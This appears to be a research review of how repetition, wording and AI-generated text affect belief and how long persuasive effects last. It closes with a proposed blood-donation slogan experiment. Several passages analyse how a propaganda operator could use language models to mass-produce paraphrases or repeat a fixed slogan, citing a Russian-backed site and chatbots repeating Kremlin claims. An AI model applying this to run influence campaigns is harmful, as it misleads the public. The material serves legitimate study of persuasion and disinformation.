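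Fazio and colleagues used a computer model of memory to investigate why the gains shrink. The model closely reproduced the curve when it stored statements less faithfully as they became more familiar, but it did not reproduce the curve when it stored every repetition equally well. People may pay less attention to something they have already seen, though the good fit does not prove that this is the cause.

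Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which readers saw a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. Trivia experiments give people no reason for such suspicion, so these experiments may overstate how much a political campaign can gain from repetition.

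For slogans that make no factual claim, ratings of liking may be a better measure than ratings of truth. People tend to like unfamiliar things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Hassan and Barber cite one analysis in which liking peaked at about 62 exposures and another in which attitudes to advertisements peaked at about 10. A campaign can therefore show a slogan too often, but these estimates differ too much to show how many exposures are too many.

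### How quickly the effect fades

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how long the effect of a single exposure lasts. In their study, 567 British adults sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then took tests immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each test used 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test.

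On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the old statements 0.68 points higher than the new ones immediately, 0.39 points higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About 21% of the initial difference therefore remained after a month. Ratings of the new statements hardly changed, so the difference shrank because ratings of the old statements fell.

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline when they compared studies with different delays. Their comparison is weaker evidence on this point because studies with longer delays also used different tasks and statements, whereas Henderson and colleagues followed the same people with the same procedure.

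Participants had seen each statement only once before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how fast belief fades after 20 exposures. How a campaign should space its repetitions is also unclear. In the text-message experiment, statements that arrived on consecutive days did as well as those spread over two weeks, but the consecutive ones also arrived closer to the final survey, which may have given them an advantage.

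If the effect of each exposure fades, a claim needs a continuing supply of new exposures, which a campaign can pay for or its audience can provide. In their review, *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) note that repetition makes people more likely to believe news headlines and more willing to share them. A familiar claim could therefore gain more exposures without further effort from the campaign.

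### How phrases change as people copy them online

People who pass on a message don't always keep its wording. MemeTracker, a project by Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg, followed more than 17 million phrases across news sites and blogs. *Memes Online* (Simmons, Adamic and Adar, 2011) used MemeTracker's records from August 2008 to April 2009 to study whether quotations, which writers are supposed to copy exactly, changed as they spread.

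Quotations were often inaccurate. In his 2008 speech accepting the Democratic nomination, Barack Obama said that John McCain would not even "follow him to the cave where he lives", meaning Osama bin Laden. 84% of mentions of this passage had the wrong words, such as "go to the cave". Someone seems to have misquoted the speech while reporting it live, and others copied the mistake.

Simmons and colleagues studied each quotation in the two days before and after its most popular day. Quotations grew longer as interest rose, then shortened after the peak. Shorter versions of a quotation also tended to have more mentions. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) distinguishes small copying slips from large cuts, which its authors think are mostly deliberate attempts to highlight one part of a quotation.

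Simmons and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simulation that included no preferences, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that people prefer short phrases. At each step, the program copied either the original or an earlier copy, cut it at two random points and kept the middle. Short phrases are more likely to stay whole because there are fewer ways to cut them. If cuts fall only between words or at the ends, a five-word phrase has 15 possible outcomes and a 20-word phrase has 210. Only one outcome in each case is the whole phrase, so the shorter phrase is 14 times as likely to come through intact.

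The simulation is much cruder than real copying, but it shows one way brevity could help a message circulate. Popular quotations may also be shorter partly because people have more time to trim a quotation that stays in the news.

Simmons and colleagues conclude that shorter phrases are more likely to persist. Their data support this only if persistence means the number of copies. A phrase's length relative to the longest version did not correlate with how much of the five-day period it covered, and five days is too short to show whether anyone still used the phrase a year later.

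Copying and pasting removes much of the advantage of being short. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) traced texts that people copied from friends' status updates, including one of at least 20 words arguing that "no one should go broke because they get sick". It found that 89% of the copies were exact. If that rate held at every step, a text copied ten times in succession would have a 31% chance of being unchanged (0.89 to the power of 10).

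### When people and language models retell a story

Psychologists study retelling under controlled conditions with transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. The first participant reads a text and rewrites it from memory or in new words, the second does the same with that version, and so on. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a chain experiment with 1,080 British participants in groups of three. Its stories came in pairs that differed in one detail. For example, one version of a story about a hospital disease outbreak blamed contaminated faeces, while the other had a neutral detail instead. Comparing how often each detail reaches the end of the chain shows whether disgust helps a detail survive.

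According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, chains of people tend to keep negative information better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than those that contradict it. These findings concern content, and a detail can survive even if none of its original words do.

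In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT the same kinds of stories and found that it kept much the same things as people, including threats, negative events and gender stereotypes. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports, however, that human retellers added more inventions of their own than ChatGPT did, and that the overall emotion of the stories stayed stable. Both results can be true if retellers keep the bad news but add enough other material to balance it.

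Longer chains show changes that are not visible after a single retelling. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3. They started with 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language.

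Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the finding that ChatGPT keeps negative information, because a model can report a massacre or a threat in polite language. But if models kept rewording a slogan that depends on an insult, the insult would probably disappear.

The models did not agree about length. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, made them longer. To describe where each chain was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

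final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to one length, *I* / (1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. In an invented example where *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4, the attractor is 1,000 characters. A text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 1,800 after one chain and 1,320 after a second. A text of 200 characters grows to 680 and then 872, so a model with such an attractor would turn a slogan into a paragraph.

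The pull towards the attractor was strongest when the models could continue the text freely and weakest when they had to rephrase it without changing its meaning. An operator can therefore limit the drift by giving strict instructions, or avoid chains by producing every version directly from the original. Simmons and colleagues saw a similar effect in people. Quotations shortened less over time among bloggers who quoted directly from *New York Times* articles than in the wider data, where many writers were copying copies.

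The models in these chains are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Perez and colleagues also measured general properties of texts and did not track whether a particular phrase survived, so the experiment can't show whether a memorable slogan resists rewording.

Models also pass claims on to people. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading AI tools on false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites and found that the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time. Someone who reads a claim online and then gets it from a chatbot has seen it twice, probably in different words.

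### One claim in a thousand wordings

Before language models, a campaign that wanted a thousand versions of a message had to pay people to write them, so it was cheaper to repeat one version. A model can write a thousand versions in minutes. Whether using many versions is a better strategy than repeating one depends on whether a paraphrase affects readers the way a repetition does.

Repeating a claim seems to increase belief in it even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues compared studies in which the test repeated a statement word for word with studies in which it repeated only the meaning. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations for exact repetition and 0.63 for paraphrases. The second figure comes from only 16 estimates, and the difference was not significant, so it would be wrong to conclude that paraphrasing works better. But the lower end of the plausible range for paraphrases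 is 0.35, about the same as the average for exact repetition. Since the words have changed, a paraphrased claim must feel true at least partly because its meaning is easier to grasp.

These studies tested one exposure followed by one paraphrase, and Ye and colleagues excluded experiments in which people saw a statement several times before rating it. Nobody appears to have compared 16 AI-written paraphrases with 16 identical copies. Over many exposures, paraphrases could be more effective because fresh wording holds readers' attention or because readers don't notice the repeated attempt to persuade them. They could also be less effective if the model gradually changes the claim.

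People probably remember a slogan better when a campaign repeats it exactly than when each post rewords it. Suppose a reader sees 16 posts making the same claim. If every post contains the same slogan, she sees both the claim and the slogan 16 times. If every post has new wording, she still sees the claim 16 times but each phrase only once. Provided that paraphrases count fully as repetitions, the text-message experiment suggests a gain in belief of about one point in both cases. No experiment seems to have measured the difference in memory for wording, but it would be surprising if people remembered a phrase as well after one exposure as after 16.

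An operator could combine repetition and variation by keeping a five-word slogan fixed and having a model vary the sentences around it, so that readers learn the slogan while the posts look different. Human campaigners already do this when they end different speeches with the same line.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University identified DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. The study *Generative propaganda*, led by Morgan Wack of Clemson, then compared the site's articles from before and after its operators began using AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output.

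To check whether greater output had made the articles worse, researchers surveyed 880 people about articles from before and after the campaign began using AI. They found no loss of persuasiveness. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles also seemed just as credible as before.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from a working propaganda operation. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI tools, because the operators did not adopt them at random and may have changed their topics or editing at the same time. The evidence also concerns news articles, and a site that publishes twice as many articles has not necessarily repeated any phrase more often.

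Other evidence suggests the site was not unusual. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-generated text became more common in collections of real disinformation after ChatGPT's release. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the detection company Alethea says AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence operations.

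These findings concern the supply of propaganda, but the illusory truth effect depends on how often each person sees a claim. If DCWeekly's extra articles had all reached its existing readers and repeated the claims in the old ones, each reader would have seen those claims twice as often. The text-message experiment suggests this would raise belief by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. If the extra articles had reached new readers instead, more people would have seen the claims, but nobody would have seen them more often. If hardly anyone had read the extra articles, doubling the output would have had almost no effect.

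## How long the effect of AI-written persuasion lasts

How much a campaign gains by repeating a message depends on how much of the earlier effect remains when people see it again. Few studies of AI persuasion measure this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments asked for people's opinions immediately after contact with the model and that few followed up later. Most existing follow-ups concern conversations, and they measure what people believe or do, not what wording they remember.

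### Retention and half-life

Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one. It is reliable only if researchers measure both effects against a control group that answers the same questions at the same times. Otherwise, they could mistake ordinary drift in opinion for the effect fading or persisting.

Retention alone doesn't show how fast an effect fades, because keeping 40% for a year is very different from keeping 40% for a week. Half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half, puts different delays on one scale. If an effect loses the same proportion every month, then

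retention = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), so *h* = *t* / log₂(1/retention)

where *t* is the delay and *h* is the half-life. If a quarter of an effect remains after two months, 1/retention is 4, log₂ 4 is 2, and the half-life is one month. The formula gives no answer if the later effect is zero or negative, and it misleads if the rate of fading changes over time.

### Television advertisements and opinion pieces

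*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known test of how long the effects of political advertising last, which took place in Texas in 2006. Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising and let the researchers randomise when the advertising began in each media market and how much television airtime the campaign bought there. Meanwhile, pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day.

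*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, so almost none of the gain remained.

Gerber and colleagues think the advertisements worked by priming, which brings certain thoughts to mind and affects people's answers only while those thoughts are fresh. If voters had instead adjusted their overall opinion of Perry as they watched, the new opinion could have outlasted their memory of the advertisement.

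The main television advertisement also appealed to state pride. It showed Texan landscapes and ended "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?" The researchers had no equally polished advertisement without the pride to compare it with, and loyalty to a state may not work like loyalty to a country. But the result shows that an expensive appeal to group pride, shown repeatedly, can lose its effect within days.

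The effects of human-written text can last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces. The pieces moved readers' views on the policy discussed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects lasted at least a month. An opinion piece gives reasons, which readers may remember, while Perry's advertisement mostly offered images and a mood. The studies also differ in that election candidates face new publicity every week, whereas readers may hear nothing more about an obscure policy for months.

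### AI conversations after one month and after ten

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. For the first conversation, on one of ten political issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained. For the second, on an issue drawn from a much wider set, 42% remained. If the effect fades at a constant rate, it halves about every three weeks (1 / log₂(1/0.36) = 0.68 months for the first conversation and 1 / log₂(1/0.42) = 0.80 months for the second).

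In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much longer follow-up, inviting back everyone whom AI or human persuaders had talked to in their later experiments. Of the original 4,055 people from the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 (about 69%) rated their views again. The median delay was ten months, but it was only about five months for people in the experiment with professional canvassers.

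| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Plausible range at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | about 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | about 5% |

(Hackenburg and colleagues give 14% for AI, presumably from unrounded figures.)

AI still led human persuaders at follow-up, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. It is less clear that AI kept a larger share of its initial effect than humans did, because the human effect at follow-up could have been as high as 1.9 points, or 26% of its initial size. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI kept at least as large a share as humans did.

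People who had talked to AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked to a human, and AI's lead remained after statistical corrections for those who did not return. The researchers had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, so they had more freedom than usual in how to analyse it. They limited that freedom by reusing their registered statistical models and changing only the outcome.

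The researchers argue that participants' desire to please them can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. They also consider whether AI's effect should have faded faster than that of human persuasion, because its long, rapid replies gave people little time to think critically and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The results show no sign of this, but the figures for human persuasion are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference.

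For AI, retention of 15% at ten months implies a half-life of 10 / log₂(1/0.147), or about 3.6 months. The uncertainty in the later effect alone would allow anything from about two to five months. Even so, the one-month and ten-month results do not fit a single rate of fading:

- With a half-life of 0.8 months, the 12.9-point effect would have fallen to about 0.002 points after ten months, but 1.9 points remained.
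- With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of the effect would have remained after one month, but the 2025 study found only 36% to 42%.

A fast early loss followed by a slow one would explain both results. If 57% of the effect disappeared within a month and the other 43% had a half-life of 6.4 months, 39% of the effect would remain after one month and 15% after ten. Many other curves would fit the same two points, so this split is only an illustration.

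The two studies differ in more than the delay, however. The 2025 figures come from GPT-4o using a mixture of persuasion strategies. The later study used six models, most of them newer, and told all of them to rely on information. If persuasion based on facts lasts longer, the effects of the 2026 conversations may have faded at a steady but slower rate. Each study reported only one follow-up date, so neither can show whether the rate of fading changed over time.

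Other experiments suggest that the effect fades quickly at first. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly to see how long a trivia statement seemed truer after one exposure. Their figures imply that the effect had a half-life of little more than a day over the first day, about 11 days over the rest of the first week, and more than three weeks over the rest of the month. A change of model or topic can't explain this slowing, but a feeling that a statement is true may not fade in the same way as a political opinion.

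*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also found a large early drop in the effect. In one experiment, 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of the effect was gone within a week. When the researchers combined this experiment with another follow-up (1,467 people in total), an effect of 0.12 standard deviations remained. It was larger (0.26) among the more extreme half of partisans, though this analysis was exploratory.

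Effects on behaviour may also fade. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and asked again how much they would donate. They could no longer detect an effect of talking to either AI or the canvassers. But the charity still had the money from the first donation. If a propagandist wants a single vote, signature or payment, the effect only has to last until the person acts.

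### Why reduced belief in conspiracy theories lasted

The strongest evidence that AI persuasion can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, in conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

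In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months and found no significant change at either date. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data that put the samples at 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The corrected record still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained two months later, though only the first experiment included the later surveys.

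The shorter delay doesn't explain why this effect held up better than the political ones, since GPT-4o's political conversations had already lost more than half of their effect after a month. Costello and colleagues attribute this to evidence tailored to each person's reasons for believing. A reader who has seen the specific claim behind her belief refuted may find it hard to return to that belief.

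*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) suggests that tailoring is not enough on its own. The study applied much the same method to psychological myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Corbett and Tangen randomly assigned 375 people to three groups. The first group discussed their most strongly held myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been given their reasons for believing it. The second read a 625-word textbook-style passage, also written by Claude, that gave accurate information without mentioning the myth directly. The control group talked with the model about something else.

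The next table shows how much more belief fell in the first two groups than in the control group. The figures are calculated from the averages Corbett and Tangen published for people who completed every survey.

| What people did | Immediately | After 10 days | After 2 months | Retention at 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with AI about the myth | 35.1 points | 29.4 points | 20.3 points | 58% |
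| Read the AI-written passage | 26.8 points | 17.5 points | 12.5 points | 47% |

Without the control group, both effects would have looked much more durable. Among people who discussed their myth with AI, average belief fell from 91 before the conversation to 52 immediately after it, and was 57 two months later, so 88% of the initial drop remained. But average belief in the control group also fell, from 89 to 75, although nobody had argued with those participants. The researchers had selected each person's highest-rated myth, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time. Answering the same survey repeatedly may also have led some people to look up the facts.

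The type of belief may matter more than tailoring. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim that evidence can undermine, while support for a policy also depends on values and current news. People who change their minds about a tax may soon hear the other side again from friends, newspapers and politicians. This would explain why Costello's effect lasted and the political ones faded, but not why correcting psychological myths, which are also factual claims, lost much of its effect. No experiment has compared the two kinds of belief using the same model, procedure and delay.

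### Small studies that found no fading

Two smaller experiments from 2026 report effects that did not fade over two weeks. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to a structured conversation about the limits of their own knowledge or to an unrelated one. The structured conversation raised scores on an intellectual humility questionnaire by 0.19 points more than the unrelated one, on a seven-point scale, and the researchers reported 102% retention after 14 days.

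That figure is less precise than it looks. The plausible range for the change between the two dates runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, which is about half of the original effect, so people could have retained only 50% of it. The study also measured how people described themselves after a lesson on why humility is good, which is quite different from a political belief that they might have to defend.

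In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and were 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those immediately after the conversation.

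The design also makes the result hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which is also the direction the chatbot argued for. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses ruled out this explanation. But ratings of the acts used for comparison started much closer to the midpoint, averaging about 5.6, so they had less room to drift the same way. These results come from so few participants that they should count for far less than the recontact of 2,782 people.

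### What is known about static messages and slogans

Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month figures of 36% and 42% are for conversations, not for the 200-word messages they also tested. Corbett and Tangen's passages are therefore some of the best evidence on how long the effect of static AI-written text lasts. Reading a passage was initially less effective than having a conversation, but about half of its effect remained after two months. By then, the difference between the two was no longer statistically reliable.

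Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, followed up people who had read AI-written articles about election rumours. Before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters each read a Breitbart article that promoted a false rumour about election fraud. Half had first read an article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that warned about the rumour and explained the facts, and the other half had read one about remote work.

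The warning reduced belief in the rumour by about 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of this was protection against the Breitbart article. Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read the warning and barely changed, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. When 3,520 of the voters answered again at least a week later, the effect on belief in the rumour was smaller but still statistically significant. The warning had also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but that effect was no longer detectable at the follow-up. The effect of one short article on a specific factual belief thus outlasted its effect on a general attitude.

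These two studies show that the effect of static AI-written text can outlast the session. They don't show what happens with a slogan, which has no room for evidence or explanation. No study appears to have followed up the persuasive effect of an AI-written slogan or compared retention of short and long AI-written messages on the same subject.

We can't assume that the 36% or 42% found for conversations also applies to slogans. In a conversation, people put their reasons into words, hear replies to their objections and spend several minutes on one issue, and any of these could help an effect last. A slogan's effect might fade within days, like that of Perry's advertisements, because a slogan only brings a feeling to mind. It might also last longer than a conversation's effect, because people remember the slogan and repeat it to themselves.

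Retention after one exposure is also only part of what a campaign needs to know, because it can show a slogan again before the first effect has gone. Suppose each exposure adds an effect *e*, and a share *r* of the existing effect survives until the next one. After the second exposure the total is *e* + *re*, after the third it is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*, and with many exposures it approaches

long-run effect = *e* / (1 − *r*)

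In an invented example, people see a slogan once a week and each exposure adds 0.1 points. With a half-life of one week, *r* is 0.5 and the effect levels off at 0.2 points. With a half-life of 15 weeks, *r* is about 0.95 and the effect levels off at about 2.2 points, 11 times as much. The formula tends to overstate the effect because it assumes the twentieth exposure adds as much as the first. In Fazio and colleagues' text-message experiment, each additional exposure added less than the one before.

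## An experiment that would test for transfer

No published study of AI persuasion appears to have tested whether a feature's effect lasts as well in AI-written text as in human-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues came close in 2026 by comparing human and AI persuaders and following people up ten months later. But they shortened only the AI's messages, so they couldn't test whether length matters more for one than the other. A fuller design would combine their human-AI comparison with the memory tests from the slogan experiments.

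### A harmless theme and a fixed claim

Some participants may still hold the new opinion months later, so the researchers should choose one that does no harm. Blood donation is a suitable topic because health services already campaign for it and a patriotic appeal sounds natural. The researchers could also publish all their messages. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled by persuasiveness could help someone train a persuasive model. Labelled slogans about giving blood carry less of that risk, though someone could still use what they reveal about wording to persuade people on another subject.

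Testing a civic theme is less realistic than testing propaganda in one respect, because hardly anyone campaigns against blood donation. An effect that lasts without opposing messages might disappear during an election.

Most people also approve of giving blood already, so a message has little room to raise approval. The researchers should test a narrower claim that people are less decided about, such as that regular donors may help hospitals more than a rush of donors after a disaster, because blood doesn't keep for long. Participants would rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Testing similar claims about smoke alarms, saving water and other civic subjects would keep the result from depending on one topic.

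Every version of a message has to make the same claim. Researchers can check this with comprehension questions like those Gligorić and colleagues used for shortened tweets, as long as they follow the same rule that nobody should be able to answer from general knowledge. For a message about blood donation, "Why do hospitals need regular donors?" is a fair question, but anyone could answer "Does giving blood help patients?" without reading the message.

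### Writing messages with and without each feature

Three features with two settings each give eight versions of a message, and two kinds of author make 16. The four short versions of one message might read like this:

| Wording | No appeal to country | Patriotic framing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Blood doesn't keep. Give regularly for others." | "Blood doesn't keep. Give regularly for Britain." |
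| Distinctive | "Blood spoils like milk. Keep hospitals stocked." | "Blood spoils like milk. Keep Britain stocked." |

All four have seven words. Without "for others", the plain patriotic version would be longer than its partner and the only one to say who benefits. The long versions would make the same point in about 40 words without adding facts. The researchers might add a paragraph with evidence as a third length, to see what is lost when the reasons are left out.

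Researchers can't write memorability into a message directly. They can only ask for features that should produce it, such as rare and concrete words or an unusual idea, and then test whether people remember the message. Even the wording is hard to control. Hodges and colleagues found that changing one word in a slogan usually changed several of its properties, because a more common substitute also tended to be more concrete and to look more like other words. They combined the properties into one score for how easy a slogan was to read, and 636 raters confirmed the difference. A transfer study could use such a score to check that plain and distinctive wording differ about as much for both kinds of author.

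Each person and each model should write every version of their own messages. If the researchers added "for Britain" to a model's slogan, the patriotic part would be human-written. For each version, they should all receive the same instructions. Checkers who don't know who wrote a message would then count its words, try the comprehension questions and say whether it appeals to country. The person or model that wrote a message would rewrite it if it failed these checks.

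The checkers should rate how strong each appeal is, as well as whether it is present, so that the researchers can compare messages of similar strength. When asked for patriotism, a person might write only "for Britain", while a model might add the flag, the war dead and a grateful nation. If the patriotic appeal helped the model's message less, the cause might be the amount of patriotism, which any author could change.

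The human slogans have to be new, because famous ones are the few that lasted and readers may already know them. The researchers should also draw messages at random from everything that passed the checks. Otherwise they might compare one author's best work with another's average. To keep AI-generated text out of the human-written messages, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A writer can still copy a slogan from a phone by hand, so supervised writing sessions would be safer.

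The models need two kinds of prompt. The first, which human writers also get, asks for "a message encouraging people to give blood regularly" and does not mention length, wording or country. Counting the features in these default messages shows each author's habits. The second prompt asks for a slogan and specifies its features, which shows what the author can do on request. Only messages from the second prompt belong in the 16 versions, because authors choose the features of default messages themselves. A separate group of readers should see the default messages, so that the researchers can also measure how well the effects of a model's ordinary writing persist.

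Using several models would add some variety but wouldn't guarantee it. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of this similarity to the shared prompt. Writing instructions for many different claims, and giving the same instructions to people and models, should therefore add more variety than using more models.

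### Showing the messages and measuring what lasts

The experiment needs separate groups of readers to measure memory and attitude change. Someone who reads 50 slogans can later say which ones she remembers, but if her attitude has changed, researchers can't tell which slogan changed it. Each person therefore reads many messages in the memory study and only one in the attitude study.

Readers in the memory study should see equal numbers of human and model slogans, and only one version of each message. Simpson and colleagues showed with images that how well people remember an item depends on what else they saw, so if most of the slogans came from one source, that source's slogans could be at a disadvantage. The unseen slogans in the test should also match the ones readers saw. For every model slogan about smoke alarms in the study list, the test should include an unseen one that a model wrote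 from the same instructions. If people had written all the unseen slogans, readers could reject them by style alone.

The researchers should also ask people how sure they are of each answer, because confidence ratings allow a more accurate correction for readiness to say "yes" than subtracting false alarms from hits. Simpson and colleagues note that the subtraction is only a rough correction, because hits and false alarms do not rise at the same rate as a person becomes readier to say "yes".

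People seldom study slogans in ordinary life, so participants should see them incidentally. Hodges and colleagues told 487 students that the study was about YouTube videos, and put a six-second advertisement before each of ten sports clips. After another task of about eight minutes, the students took a surprise memory test and scored 59% for slogans with harder wording and 44% for easier versions. Both scores were about 20 points lower, and more realistic, than in the earlier test, where students had rated each slogan as they read it.

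In the attitude study, people would see their blood-donation message 1, 4 or 16 times over two weeks. Everyone would receive 16 messages on the same schedule, with unrelated messages making up the rest, and would see the blood-donation message on the last day. Otherwise, people who saw it only once might also have seen it longest ago, and the researchers could confuse the effect of repetition with the effect of delay.

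Participants would be tested immediately, then after a week, a month and six months. A recognition test shows people the slogans again, which could help them remember. The researchers should therefore divide each person's slogans into four sets and test a different set each time, as Henderson and colleagues did with trivia. Opinions can't be divided this way, but leaving a random tenth of the attitude participants out of the early surveys would show whether answering them affects later answers.

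On each date, participants should write down the slogans they can recall before they take the recognition test, because that test shows them the slogans. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* used language models to help analyse people's memories of stories. A model could also score the recalled slogans, with people checking a sample.

A control group would read 16 messages on other subjects and answer the same questions about blood donation. Without this group, the researchers could not calculate retention or tell whether any of the messages had changed opinions. The test for transfer does not strictly need the group, because it compares versions of a message with each other.

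To measure circulation, the researchers would have new participants pass the same messages along transmission chains of five people. Each person would read the message, wait ten minutes and then write down what she would tell a friend. At the end of each chain, the researchers would check whether the claim and the exact phrase had survived. If each person keeps the phrase 90% of the time, it survives in 59% of chains, compared with 33% if each keeps it 80% of the time. Participants should also be able to decline to pass the message on, as people often do with real messages.

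### The regression and what each term means

To test whether brevity transfers, the researchers would fit this regression to people's agreement with the claim:

agreement = β₀ + β₁·Model + β₂·Short + β₃·(Model × Short) + β₄·Before + message + error

"Model" is 1 if a model wrote the message and 0 if a person did. "Short" is 1 for a short message and 0 for a long one. "Before" is how far the reader's earlier rating was above or below average. The "message" term allows some messages to be more persuasive than others of the same version, and "error" covers the remaining differences between readers. The first four coefficients then mean the following:

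- β₀ is the average agreement after a long human message.
- β₁ is how much higher or lower agreement is after a long message by a model.
- β₂ is the effect of brevity in human text.
- β₃ is the author-by-feature interaction, which is the effect of brevity in model text minus its effect in human text.

The effect of brevity in model text is therefore β₂ + β₃. Suppose average agreement is 60 after long human messages, 62 after short human ones, 63 after long model ones and 64 after short model ones. Then β₁ is 3, β₂ is 2 and β₃ is (64 − 63) − (62 − 60), or −1. The model's messages persuade better at either length, but shortening them raises agreement by only 1 point, compared with 2 points for human messages.

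When the two settings are coded 0 and 1, β₂ is the effect of brevity in the setting coded 0, but it is easy to mistake for the overall effect. A reader's comment under the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes this error in a study of hospitals. The coefficient for leadership was about +1 and its interaction with being a large hospital was about −1, which implied that leadership had no effect in large hospitals. The researchers concluded instead that leadership mattered in general and mattered more in small hospitals. Coding the settings as −0.5 and +0.5 makes β₂ the average of the effects in human and model text, and does not change β₃.

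The full regression would have similar terms for distinctive wording and patriotic framing. Because the 16 versions combine the features in every possible way, the experiment can test all three on the same participants. The memory study also needs a term for each person, since some people have better memories than others.

Whether a feature counts as transferring can depend on whether its effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose distinctive wording increases recognition from 50% to 70% for human slogans and from 80% to 90% for model slogans. The gains are 20 and 10 points, so the feature seems to work half as well for model slogans. But the odds of recognition (the chance of recognising a slogan divided by the chance of missing it) are multiplied by about 2.3 in both cases. The researchers should therefore choose between points and odds before they see the results.

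### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A feature transfers if it has a positive effect in model text and that effect is close enough to the effect in human text. The researchers have to define "close enough" in advance. Without the first condition, a feature that has no effect in either kind of text would count as transferring.

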